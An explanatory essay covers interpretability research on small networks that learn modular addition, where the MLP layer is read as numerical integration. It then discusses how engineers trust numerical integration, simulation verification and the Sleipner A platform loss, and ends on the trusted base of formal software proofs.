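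$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\left(\cos k(a+b),\ \sin k(a+b)\right),$$

and the logit for c is then

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The only difference from the clock formula is the factor in front, which is a weakness. When a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Exact opposites can't occur when p is odd, but for p = 59 the factor still drops to 0.027 for the worst pairs, so their scores almost disappear on that circle. The network has to rely on other circles for these pairs. With only one circle left, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right.

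Zhong and colleagues had several reasons to think this network was not a clock. A clock multiplies its two inputs, so a small change to the point for a generally affects the logits differently from a small change to the point for b. In the network with fixed attention, the two effects were 99 per cent alike, compared with 33 per cent in an ordinary network. When they kept one circle and removed the rest, the pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

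"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports limits to its result. Only about a third of its one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. One wide network with ordinary attention still learned the pizza algorithm, so a researcher can't infer the algorithm from the architecture.

How does the MLP layer double an angle? For this network Zhong and colleagues established that it does by running it on every input. They didn't ignore the inside of the layer entirely, though. In an appendix they point out that

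$$|\cos t|-|\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two neurons can make an absolute value. This is a rough approximation, since at t = π/8 the left side is 0.54 and the right side 0.71, and they report that trained networks use something more complicated. For a related network without attention, they printed the weights of all 44 neurons that serve one circle. (The neuron that computes 0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253 is the first on this list.) They moved the input point round the circle, added up the outputs and got a curve very close to 8 cos(2t + 2).

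So anyone could check every number. But the list doesn't explain why 44 irregular terms should add up to a clean wave, and someone who retrained the network would get different numbers and have to repeat the plot. Yip and colleagues' complaint of a black box is right about the explanation, but Zhong and colleagues disclosed more than the complaint suggests.

Whether clock and pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates (for frequency 12, numbers five apart), and only the right answer is in every set. At that level the two networks do the same thing, but this doesn't explain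 the MLP layer any better.

### The layer as an integral

Yip and colleagues rewrote each neuron's weights as waves. A wave has a frequency, a size and a phase φ, the angle by which it is shifted. The weights of the 512 neurons look much less irregular in this form.

Nearly every neuron has one main frequency, which is the same in its input and output weights. The layer therefore splits into four groups of neurons, for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and a researcher can study each group separately. Within a group, the phase of a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of its input weights, and the input phases are spread around the whole circle. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring input phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons in that group.

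Put together, one group contributes the following to the logit for c:

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\pm\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$$

The sign is that of cos(k(a − b)/2), and w_i is the overall strength of neuron i. Yip and colleagues recognised this sum as quadrature, the estimation of an integral by a weighted sum of a function's values at finitely many points. Each neuron is one box under a curve. Its phase determines where the box stands, its strength w_i is the width, and the rest of the expression is the height. With more and more neurons, the sum would approach

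$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\pm\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos k(a+b-c).$$

Up to the constant 2/3, the right-hand side is exactly what the last step of the algorithm needs.

One can derive the integral by splitting ReLU in two, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. Write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ and δ for k(a + b − c). As φ goes once round the circle, so does θ, and the last factor becomes

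$$\cos(kc+2\phi)=\cos(2\theta-\delta)=\cos 2\theta\cos\delta+\sin 2\theta\sin\delta.$$

The x/2 term contributes ½ cos θ cos(2θ − δ) to the integrand. Adding π to θ changes the sign of cos θ but not of cos(2θ − δ), so values half a turn apart cancel and the term integrates to zero over a full turn.

In the |x|/2 half, the term with sin 2θ also cancels, because |cos θ| is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves

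$$\tfrac12\cos\delta\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}|\cos\theta|\cos 2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43\cdot\cos\delta=\tfrac23\cos k(a+b-c).$$

The ± has gone as well, because x and −x have the same absolute value.

This finally explains how the layer doubles a frequency. The layer has no squaring operation, but ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and for this purpose an absolute value works about as well as a square. Taking the absolute value of a wave folds its lower half upwards, so |cos θ| repeats twice per turn, while cos θ repeats once. It contains a constant, a wave of twice the original frequency and some faster waves, but nothing at the original frequency. Because the output phases are doubled, the neurons' double-frequency waves add up while everything else cancels.

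### Counting the boxes

We can test the estimate with a limited number of boxes on the curve from the last step, |cos x| cos 2x, over a full period. The exact area is 4/3. We use N boxes of equal width, with the first centred on x = 0. When N = 8, the curve's height is 1 at the box centres x = 0 and x = π and zero at the other six, so the estimate is 2 × 2π/8 = 1.571, which is 18 per cent too high.

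Someone who didn't know the exact area could still put an upper bound on the error. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the middle of a box, the curve differs from the top of the box by at most 2d. The total error is then at most w²/2 for a box of width w, and at most 2π²/N for all N boxes.

| Boxes | Estimate | True error | Error the slope guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
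| 8 | 1.571 | 18% | at most 185% |
| 16 | 1.387 | 4% | at most 93% |
| 32 | 1.346 | 1% | at most 46% |

The guarantee for eight boxes is vacuous, since answering "zero" without looking at the curve would give an error of only 100 per cent. Doubling the number of boxes cuts the true error to about a quarter but only halves the guaranteed error. The slope argument assumes the largest possible error everywhere, always in the same direction. In fact, the estimate is too high in some places and too low in others, and most of these errors cancel.

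The trained layer shows the same gap. Yip and colleagues measured the actual error by trying every input and found that it was between 0.03 and 0.05 of the integral, depending on the frequency. Using the slope, they could prove only that the error is at most 0.48 to 0.70. They divide by the integral's average size over all inputs, about 0.85, while the table above divides by its peak of 4/3. The provable figures also include an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double.

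Much weaker bounds are still worth having because they take so little computation. The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so a computer only has to go through the neurons' phases and widths once to cover all 59³ = 205,379 combinations, in time proportional to the size of the layer. A compact proof aims for a guarantee that can be computed this quickly. A bound of 0.70 is a weak guarantee in practice, and it covers the integral, not the accuracy of the whole network. But this method could not have produced a bound below 1 if the phases and widths had no connection with an integral.

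To see whether one network was typical, Yip and colleagues trained 151 in total from different random starting points. They call 100 of them good because the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron considered. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatches among 512 neurons. Of the 100 good networks, 78 had closely doubled phases at every key frequency, and 54 had phases roughly uniform around the circle. They also examined each frequency of each good network separately, which gave 358 cases. The actual errors were all below 0.1 in 82 per cent of these cases, and for that group the typical provable bound was a little under half of the integral's average size.

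They conclude that most trained networks integrate in this way. That seems right as a rough picture, but networks don't usually have all of these regularities. Anyone who wanted to claim that this layer integrates in a newly trained network would have to check that network's weights first.

### What the open layer explained about the logits

Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula fit their network's logits less well than the clock formula, which was supposed to belong to a different kind of network. The pizza formula gave an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the clock formula gave 0.98. If the MLP layer did only what the pizza formula describes, the logits should follow that formula more closely than they do.

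One could have noticed this discrepancy without opening the layer, but explaining it required splitting ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits from |x|/2, the result reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock. So the absolute value carries out the pizza algorithm, and something in the x/2 half then masks it.

That half integrates to zero for a neuron's main frequency. But most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, which is nearly always twice the main one. A neuron in the group for frequency 12 responds slightly to frequency 24 as well. The phase of this second wave is about twice the main phase plus half a turn, so it has the same 2φ in it as the output weights. The two therefore don't cancel, and the x/2 half contributes a multiple of

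$$-\cos k(a-b)\,\cos k(a+b-c).$$

When a and b are opposite each other, cos k(a − b) is −1, and this term raises the score of the right answer where the pizza part is weakest. When a equals b, it lowers the score, but the pizza part is strongest there. If the pizza part has strength 12 and the correction has strength 4, which is about the size Yip and colleagues measured, the total strength is 12 − 4 = 8 for equal numbers, 8.5 for numbers a quarter of the circle apart, and 4 for opposite numbers. The pizza part alone would give 12, 8.5 and 0. With the correction, the strength depends much less on a − b, and in the clock formula it does not depend on a − b at all.

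Zhong and colleagues had seen this correction in 2023. They noticed extra circles with doubled steps in the embedding, called them "accompanying pizzas", and wrote down the same formula for what they do. But removing these circles from the trained network only reduced its accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent, so they concluded that the circles play no significant role in the final predictions. This is correct for accuracy, but the circles affect how confident the network is on its hardest inputs.

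This also resolves an apparent conflict in the evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance, but they had first removed every circle except one, which also removed the correction. Their description of the layer was accurate for the main frequency but omitted a second, smaller function of the layer. That function changes which formula best describes the whole network's output.

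### Where the new account stops

The integral explains why a very wide layer would double the frequency, but it doesn't fully explain why 116 unevenly placed neurons come within 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues write that their bounds are far from the actual error because "we don't completely understand numerical integration". The boxes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The excess from an overlap partly cancels the shortage from a neighbouring gap, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect without trying the inputs, which takes a lot of computation.

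The phases for frequency 12 are only slightly more even than chance would make them. The gaps between them average 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.049, and for points scattered at random around a circle the two figures would be about equal. (The test for "roughly uniform", which 54 of the good networks passed, requires only that the average gap be larger than the standard deviation, so phases barely more even than random scatter can pass.) Yet by a rough calculation, 116 boxes of equal width at random positions would typically give an error of about a quarter of the integral's average size, while the trained layer's error is a twentieth. The widths presumably make up for the uneven positions. If so, training has adjusted each neuron's strength to suit the phases of its neighbours, and nobody has described how.

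The provable bound covers only the main frequency in the |x|/2 half. A bound on the logits would also have to include the layer's constant offsets, the x/2 half and the path that carries the old vector around the layer. Yip and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in a neuron's third-strongest frequency in one case, but could find none in the fourth. They describe the work as highly labour-intensive, although it covered only one layer of a very small network.

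An explanation that ends in "the neurons carry out numerical integration" therefore still contains a black box. It is a smaller and better one than "this layer doubles the frequency", because people have long studied numerical integration and because the new description can be wrong in ways researchers can measure. However, an engineer who uses a numerical integration routine normally knows how its sample points were chosen.

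### Cancellation, and networks built differently

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the cancellation more exactly than the integral account of two years earlier, though for a simpler network. The network has no attention, no constant offsets and no path around the layer, and it adds modulo 23 with 512 ReLU neurons. They mostly trained it on every pair. Each neuron again had a single frequency and an output phase double its input phase, and the phases were spread around the circle. With so many neurons for such a small p, the network used all 11 possible frequencies, whereas the network of Yip and colleagues uses four out of 29.

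He and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the finished network with other functions, without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x³, or with x, which keeps only the linear half, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the same as guessing. An even function, one that treats x and −x alike, is therefore enough for this network. The experiment tests the split into two halves directly, and more convincingly than any fit to the logits, because it measures what happens when the layer is changed.

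Their theory takes advantage of this by using x² in place of ReLU. For inputs x and y, and for a possible answer j, one neuron with phase φ then contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\tfrac{k(x-y)}{2}\left[\cos k(x+y-j)+2\cos(kj+2\phi)+\cos(k(x+y+j)+4\phi)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the signal. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase φ. If the sines and cosines of 2φ and 4φ all sum to zero across the neurons in a group, the noise disappears. Three neurons per frequency are enough if their phases are a third of a turn apart.

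With ReLU, the cancellation is never exact. The sharp corner in |x| means that |cos θ| contains waves at every even multiple of the original frequency, although they shrink quickly as the multiple grows. The phases would have to balance at all of these multiples, and a finite set of neurons can only come close. Measuring how well the trained phases and widths balance at each multiple would probably give a tighter guarantee than the slope of the curve does.

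The theory of He and colleagues also shows how the pizza algorithm's weakness appears when the network uses every frequency. Even with perfectly balanced phases, the network scores two wrong answers, 2x and 2y, too highly. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. Apart from a small constant shared by all answers, the true peak has height 11.5 and each false peak has height 5.75. The right answer still has the highest score, and the margin is wide if the weights are large enough.

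He and colleagues call their account a full mechanistic interpretation, and it is complete for the idealised network with x². For the ReLU network they trained, it holds only if the swap of functions changed nothing important, which they support with accuracy figures but have not proved. Not every detail carries over to the transformer, either. The x/2 half cancels in their network but provides the correction for opposite pairs in the network of Yip and colleagues.

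Some of the regularities depend on the architecture. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97. This network has separate input weights for a and b, whereas the transformer with fixed attention adds the two embeddings before they reach any neuron. The input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines. The output phase equalled the sum of the two input phases. The doubling that Yip and colleagues found is the special case in which both inputs have the same phase.

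Swaroop also built networks from scratch with cosine weights and random phases, which show how the cancellation improves with width. These networks got 13 per cent of sums right with 32 ReLU neurons, 75 per cent with 128, and 98 per cent with 256. Swaroop proves that accuracy becomes perfect in the limit of infinitely many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar network with separate embeddings and derives the waves from the statistics of the training data, without assuming in advance that waves are the right description.

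Another of Swaroop's experiments shows that an idealised description can perform far better than the network it describes. Some of the networks learned from data in which 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, and they got only 0.4 per cent of unseen sums right. When Swaroop extracted each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the algorithm was already latent in the weights, but the idealised version is not an accurate account of a network that gets nearly all unseen sums wrong. Nanda and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they restricted the neurons to the terms in the clock algorithm. The loss fell by 77 per cent because the restriction left out other things that the real layer does.

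Training doesn't guarantee the clean structure either. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) considers a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay, which is normally used to keep weights small. From a range of starting points that has positive probability, the neuron becomes inactive and ends with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. This disproves the general claim that training on modular addition always drives a neuron to a single frequency. It doesn't contradict the results for wide networks, because one neuron could never learn the whole task.

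Other researchers have begun to use the circuit as a known part. *Assign and Add (2026)* studies a network that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. To identify what one of the network's MLP layers does, the paper compares the inputs to a single neuron, number 70, with a formula that Andrey Gromov published in 2023 for a network that squares instead of using ReLU. The match is nearly perfect, and the paper concludes that the layer probably contains the circuit already described in the literature. A match on one neuron's inputs is consistent with this conclusion, but it doesn't test whether the output phases are doubled or whether the phases of the other neurons are balanced. The layer could not add without both properties.

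## Numerical integration as engineers trust it

An engineer who uses a library routine to integrate the pressure over an aircraft wing relies on a theorem that somebody else proved. A careful engineer checks that the problem meets the theorem's conditions, or at least watches for signs that it doesn't.

### The theorem and its conditions

The equal boxes under the curve |cos x| cos 2x were an example of the midpoint rule, which is about the simplest method of quadrature. In general the range runs from a to b and contains n boxes, or panels, of width h. Suppose that the function f has a continuous second derivative f″, which measures how sharply its graph bends. Then the estimate Mₙ satisfies

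$$\int_a^b f(x)\,dx - M_n = \frac{(b-a)\,h^2}{24}\,f''(\xi)$$

for some point ξ between a and b.

If the graph were a straight line across a panel, the rectangle would have exactly the right area, because its errors on either side of the midpoint would cancel. A curved graph departs from its tangent at the midpoint by about ½f″ times the squared distance from the midpoint, which adds up to f″h³/24 over the whole panel. Multiplying this by the number of panels, (b − a)/h, gives the formula.

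ξ is usually unknown, but the largest absolute value of f″ on the interval limits the error. For eˣ between 0 and 1, the true area is 1.71828. Four panels give 1.71382, which is 0.0045 too low, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.0071. Because the formula contains h², doubling the number of panels cuts the error to about a quarter.

A function with a kink, such as |x| or ReLU, has no second derivative at the kink, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With the midpoint rule, the kink affects only the panel it falls in and adds an error of at most Jh²/8, where J is the change in slope. The total error therefore still shrinks roughly like h² in the long run, but it no longer drops by a steady factor because it also depends on where in its panel the kink falls. The table compares eˣ with |x − 0.3| for x between 0 and 1.

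| Panels | Error for eˣ | Error for the kinked function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0178 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

Rules that converge faster on smooth functions lose more accuracy when the function has a kink. Simpson's rule fits parabolas instead of rectangles, and its error shrinks like h⁴ on a smooth function, but a single kink slows this to h². Equally spaced boxes normally converge extremely fast on a smooth periodic curve, and kinks slow them in the same way. The curve |cos x| cos 2x from the addition network has two kinks per period. Replacing |cos x| with cos² x would remove them, and eight boxes would then give the exact area.

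A graph that starts out vertical is harder to integrate numerically than one with a kink. In *Adaptive Quadrature*, Gander and Gautschi (2000) used a standard MATLAB routine to integrate √x from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. After 800 evaluations, it returned an answer with only six correct digits and a warning that the function probably had a singularity. This failure is acceptable because the user at least finds out about it.

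### Deciding when to stop refining

In practice, a long program often computes the function, and nobody knows a bound on its second derivative. Engineers then estimate the error by comparing successive answers. If doubling the number of panels quarters the error, the gap between two successive answers is three times the error remaining in the better one. For eˣ, two panels give 1.70051 and four give 1.71382. A third of the gap is 0.00443, and the true error is 0.00447. Adding the estimated error to the better answer gives 1.71825, which is more than a hundred times closer to the truth. Numerical analysts call this Richardson extrapolation.

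Adaptive routines make the same sort of comparison panel by panel and subdivide only where the estimated error is too large. For Simpson's rule, the gap between the two results is 15 times the remaining error, provided the function's fourth derivative hardly changes across the panel. A routine from 1962 used the whole gap as its error estimate. Gonnet (2010), in *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature*, considers the extra factor of 15 a good safeguard when the fourth derivative does change. Another early routine, at its highest setting, overestimated its error by a factor of more than five million, which is safe but wastes a lot of computation.

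Gonnet also points out that an adaptive routine can fail only through its error estimate. With exact estimates, it would converge to the right answer for any function that has an integral. So an engineer who trusts the answer is trusting the estimate, which can be wrong. For the kinked function, four panels and eight panels both give 0.2875. Because the two results match, the estimated error is zero, but the true area is 0.29.

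William Kahan, the mathematician behind the integration key on Hewlett-Packard's HP-34C calculator, guarded against this sort of accident. He explains in the Hewlett-Packard Journal (1980) that the calculator accepts an answer only when three successive estimates agree. For the kinked function, this rule would require a sixteen-panel estimate, which is 0.2898 and shows that the earlier agreement was a coincidence. The rule can require up to about four times as many samples as someone who knew in advance when to stop would need. Three estimates can still agree by accident, but Kahan judged the remaining risk too small to justify more computation.

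The owner's handbook left out the formulas for the sample points because owners didn't need them. Most people could treat the ∫ key as a black box, but anyone curious enough could find out how it worked. Hackaday's *Its 1979 what exactly did that ∫ key do* (2026) describes how a hobbyist, Michel Jean, programmed several integration algorithms and identified Kahan's by comparing their results with the calculators'.

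Simulations of airflow or stress use a grid or mesh in place of panels. In 1994 the fluid dynamicist Patrick Roache proposed a uniform way to report comparisons between grids, the grid convergence index:

$$\mathrm{GCI} = \frac{F_s}{r^p-1}\cdot\frac{|f_{\text{fine}}-f_{\text{coarse}}|}{|f_{\text{fine}}|}$$

Here r is the ratio of the two grid spacings, p is the power such that the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing raised to p, and F_s is a safety factor, usually 3 when comparing two grids and 1.25 when comparing three. With a factor of 1.25, the index for eˣ on four panels is 0.32 per cent, and the true error is 0.26 per cent.

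The safety factor is smaller with a third grid because the engineer can calculate p instead of assuming it. For eˣ with one, two and four panels, the gaps between successive answers are 0.0518 and 0.0133, which makes p about 1.96, close to the theoretical 2. For the kinked function with two, four and eight panels, the second gap is zero and p comes out infinite, so an engineer would know that something was wrong.

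A simulation usually also has to solve a large set of equations, which the computer often does by improving a guess step by step. Continuing achieves little once the solver's error is well below the discretisation error, which comes from the mesh. If the mesh makes the answer uncertain by 1 per cent, an engineer might stop the solver when its error reaches 0.1 per cent. However, the error can still be large when the steps are small. If each step removes only a hundredth of the remaining error, a step that changes the answer by 0.1 still leaves an error of about 10.

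### When the data are uncertain too

James Wilkinson, a British numerical analyst, judged a computed answer by what data would make it exactly right, rather than by how far it was from the true answer. The distance between those data and the real data is the backward error. For example, 1.414 is the exact square root of 1.999396, so as an answer for the square root of 2, it has a backward error of 0.000604. If the 2 came from an instrument accurate to 0.001, then 1.414 is as good an answer as the measurement can support, and there is no reason to compute more digits.

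A small backward error shows that the routine is not at fault, but its answer can still be far off if the problem is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 changes the solution to x = 0, y = 2. A routine that returned 0 and 2 for the original equations would have a backward error of only 0.001, yet both numbers would be wrong by 1. An engineer who needs x has to measure the inputs more accurately or pose the problem differently.

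Kahan built a similar idea into the HP-34C. The user sets how many digits of the function matter, which in effect draws a ribbon around its graph. The calculator estimates the area under some graph that lies inside the ribbon and reports half the ribbon's area as the uncertainty. Other integrators let the user demand a certain accuracy for the integral itself. Kahan called this "wishful thinking", because they will report that accuracy even when the function's values are too rough to justify it.

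Errors within tolerance can still cause problems in a later calculation. To find a volume, a programmer may integrate over y inside an integral over x. For each x the inner routine returns an answer that is close enough, but its small error varies erratically from one x to the next. The manual of the NAG Library, a collection of numerical routines, warns that the outer routine may then have to integrate a "jagged" function, which is hard to do accurately. The inner routine is only meant to return close answers, but the outer routine also needs those answers to vary smoothly with x. MATH77, another library, deals with part of this problem by passing the inner error estimates to the outer routine.

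### A function to fool any routine

None of these methods helps if the function does something important between the sample points. Kahan gave a recipe for deceiving any integration routine that can run a function at finitely many points but can't read its formula. First ask the routine to integrate the function that is zero everywhere, and write down the points u₁, …, uₙ at which it samples. Then ask it to integrate

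$$f(u) = \big((u-u_1)(u-u_2)\cdots(u-u_n)\big)^2$$

over the same range. This function is zero at every sample point and positive everywhere else. The routine receives exactly the values it received before, so it returns the same answer, zero. Adaptive routines are no safer, because they choose each new point on the basis of values they already have.

Kahan tried this on the HP-34C calculator. To integrate the zero function from −128 to 128, the calculator sampled it at 0, ±47, ±88 and ±117. Kahan then entered the squared product for those seven points, which is zero at each of them. The calculator again answered 0, though the true integral is about 1.31 × 10²⁸. Nearly three quarters of the area lies under two spikes that together take up less than 4 per cent of the range. Integrating from 0 to 128 and doubling the result gives the right answer, because the one remaining spike is then twice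 as wide relative to the range.

James Lyness, who published the first rigorous analysis of an adaptive integrator in 1969, also stressed in later work that automatic routines can't be completely reliable. The problem extends beyond calculators. Dodier (2012) points out in *how to "fool" Gauss-Kronrod 21-point rule* that the adaptive routine QAGS gives the same result for any two functions that agree at its sample points, however much their integrals differ. Asking for more digits may not help. *More about Integration*, part of the manual for a later HP calculator, the 35s, gives an example of a spike near the origin that the calculator would miss even at its highest precision.

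The manual adds that such functions are so unusual that owners are unlikely to meet one. This is a claim about the problems people solve on their calculators, and no theorem supports it. It's a reasonable assumption for the pressure on a wing, which mostly varies smoothly, and aerodynamicists know to look out for exceptions such as shock waves. It would be a bad assumption if somebody had chosen the function to defeat the routine.

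Kahan's recipe fails if the integrator samples at random points, because nobody can write down the points in advance. But the result is only probably accurate, and its error shrinks like 1/√n, compared with 1/n² for evenly spaced samples. Random samples would still usually miss a narrow enough spike.

The midpoint theorem still holds here. Its error bound includes the second derivative, and Kahan's function bends so sharply that the bound is enormous. A guarantee requires information about the function between the samples, which the samples can't provide.

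Interval methods, which the American mathematician Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, get this information from the formula. The computer evaluates the function on a whole range of inputs at once and returns limits that contain every possible output. For example, u²(1 − u)² is zero at u = 0 and u = 1, so a routine that sampled only those points would return 0 for the area between them, which is actually 1/30, or about 0.033. For any u between 0.25 and 0.5, u² lies between 0.0625 and 0.25, and (1 − u)² lies between 0.25 and 0.5625, so their product must lie between about 0.016 and 0.141. Doing the same for the other three quarters of the range and adding the areas proves that the total is between 0.008 and 0.102. These limits are loose, but they rule out zero, and dividing the range into narrower pieces tightens them.

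A programmer can also use interval arithmetic to find the bounds on f″ that the midpoint theorem needs. These bounds tend to be too wide when a variable appears more than once. For u between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts u − u between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. The computer also has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, because ordinary rounding can invalidate the guarantee, as it has in some neural network verifiers. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the function's formula, so the function can no longer be a black box.

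### Checking the program, the mesh and the model

A simulation can be wrong because the program has a bug, the mesh is too coarse, or the equations don't describe the real object. Roache's work and the 2010 textbook by William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy treat these as separate problems that need separate evidence. So do the standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, including V&V 10 for solid structures and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer.

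In code verification, engineers look for bugs by running the program on problems with known solutions and checking that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. For a smooth function, if a midpoint routine's error only halves when the number of panels doubles, the routine probably has a bug. When no suitable known solution exists, engineers can manufacture one by choosing the answer first and working out what loads would produce it.

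Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular calculation, for example with the grid convergence index. It is needed even when a program does well on test problems, because a correct program can still give an inaccurate answer on a coarse mesh.

Validation compares a simulation with measurements of the real system. Roache described verification as solving the equations right and validation as solving the right equations. Verification should come first, because the errors from a coarse mesh and a wrong equation can cancel, and the simulation will then match one experiment and fail on the next.

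### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, a crew in a fjord near Stavanger was lowering the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A into the water so that it could receive its deck. The base was 110 metres high and had 24 large cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. Small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and so filled with seawater. When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall failed, and water rushed into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. The 22 people on board escaped, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about 700 million dollars.

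The designers had calculated the forces in the base with the finite element method. This method divides a structure into blocks, or elements, calculates the forces at a few points in each, and interpolates between them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the owner's investigators found that the model had 23,000 elements, and that its shear forces in the area that failed were only 53 per cent of the correct values. (Shear is force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43 or 45 per cent, not 47.)

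In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) used internal reports and interviews to reconstruct how the mesh became so poor in that area. The designers had found the tricell walls too long for their thickness, so they filled in the sharp corners of the tricells, adding a triangular element to the model at each one. This reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Some elements were also 13 or 26 degrees out of square, though according to the team's handbook, results would generally be good up to 45 degrees. Outside reviewers expressed concern about irregular elements, and the team corrected some of them but decided that the ones in the tricells didn't matter.

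NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) uses a simplified tricell to show the one-line calculation that the engineers could have done instead. Suppose that water presses on a wall 5 metres long with a force of 1 newton per square metre. The total force on each metre of height is 5 newtons, and by symmetry each end carries half of it, so the shear force at each end is exactly 2.5 newtons.

Shear is zero in the middle of the wall and rises in a straight line towards the ends. In the NAFEMS example, a coarse mesh of rectangular elements gives the correct average shear stress halfway between the middle and the end. Extending the line to the end gives 2.5 newtons again. With skewed elements like Sleipner's, the result at the halfway point is about 48 per cent off. An engineer who took that figure for the largest shear force in the wall would be about 62 per cent off.

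Code verification would probably not have revealed the problem, because the software was a standard package and the elements work well when they are rectangular. Solution verification would have shown that something was wrong, since refining the mesh around one tricell would have changed the shear force. But it might not have given the right number quickly, because the idealised model has a sharp corner where the stress is infinite, and one common way of extracting the shear force still left a spread of about 20 per cent on the finest mesh NAFEMS tried. The best check was to calculate the load on the wall and halve it. Engineers then designed the replacement platform by hand, and had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived.

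Even the correct shear force might not have saved the first platform. The designers estimated the wall's strength with a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Collins and colleagues report that this formula predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but the wall failed at about 65. The design required the wall to withstand 105 metres, the 70 it would face times a safety factor of 1.5. So it seems that a designer who used this formula with the correct force could still have approved the wall. The owner's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

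The problem with the formula was one of validation, so only experiments could settle it. After the accident, the builder commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause (Draugen Industriminne, *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, 2018). Collins and Vecchio, whose model of reinforced concrete was based on extensive experiments, calculated that the wall would fail at 62 metres.

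Wackers rejects the usual view that the designers made fundamental errors. No rule prohibited skewed elements, an earlier platform had similar ones in its domes, and the design passed every review. Wackers argues that the mistakes only look obvious to people who know the outcome. That seems fair to the designers, but it doesn't justify their reliance on the mesh. Skewed elements had worked well in the domes, but nobody had tested whether they would also work in a straight wall under heavy shear.

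Ivar Holand (1997), writing for SINTEF, the research institute that advised the owner's investigators, called for commercial software to warn users automatically when a model risks this sort of error. This has only partly happened. Stupar, Jotanović and Tomić, in *Numerical assessment of shear force redistribution in beam-slab systems*, describe a different mismatch, between certain beam and plate elements, that can also make a program grossly underestimate shear. Most commercial packages still let engineers combine these elements.

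## What proofs of software take on trust

Sleipner's designers never had to state that they were relying on skewed elements to give good results in a straight, heavily loaded wall. Formal verification makes such assumptions harder to leave unstated. An engineer writes a specification, a precise description of what a program should do, and then a mathematical proof that the program does it. A program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier steps or from a stated assumption.

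The trusted base of a software proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold but that the proof doesn't check. It includes the specification, the checker, and whatever the engineer assumes about the hardware and other software. These are the proof's black boxes, and a reader can look up what they are.

The specification is also taken on trust, because no proof can show that it states the right requirements. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

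The checker is usually a smaller worry. In Isabelle/HOL, a widely used system for writing proofs, only a small core of code can declare something a theorem. The programs that search for proofs can be complicated and full of bugs without making the theorems less trustworthy, because the core checks every step they produce.

### Contracts between parts

Engineers use contracts to divide large proofs into pieces. A contract's condition on the inputs is called its assumption. Engineers join the pieces through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove each contract separately and then check that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others.

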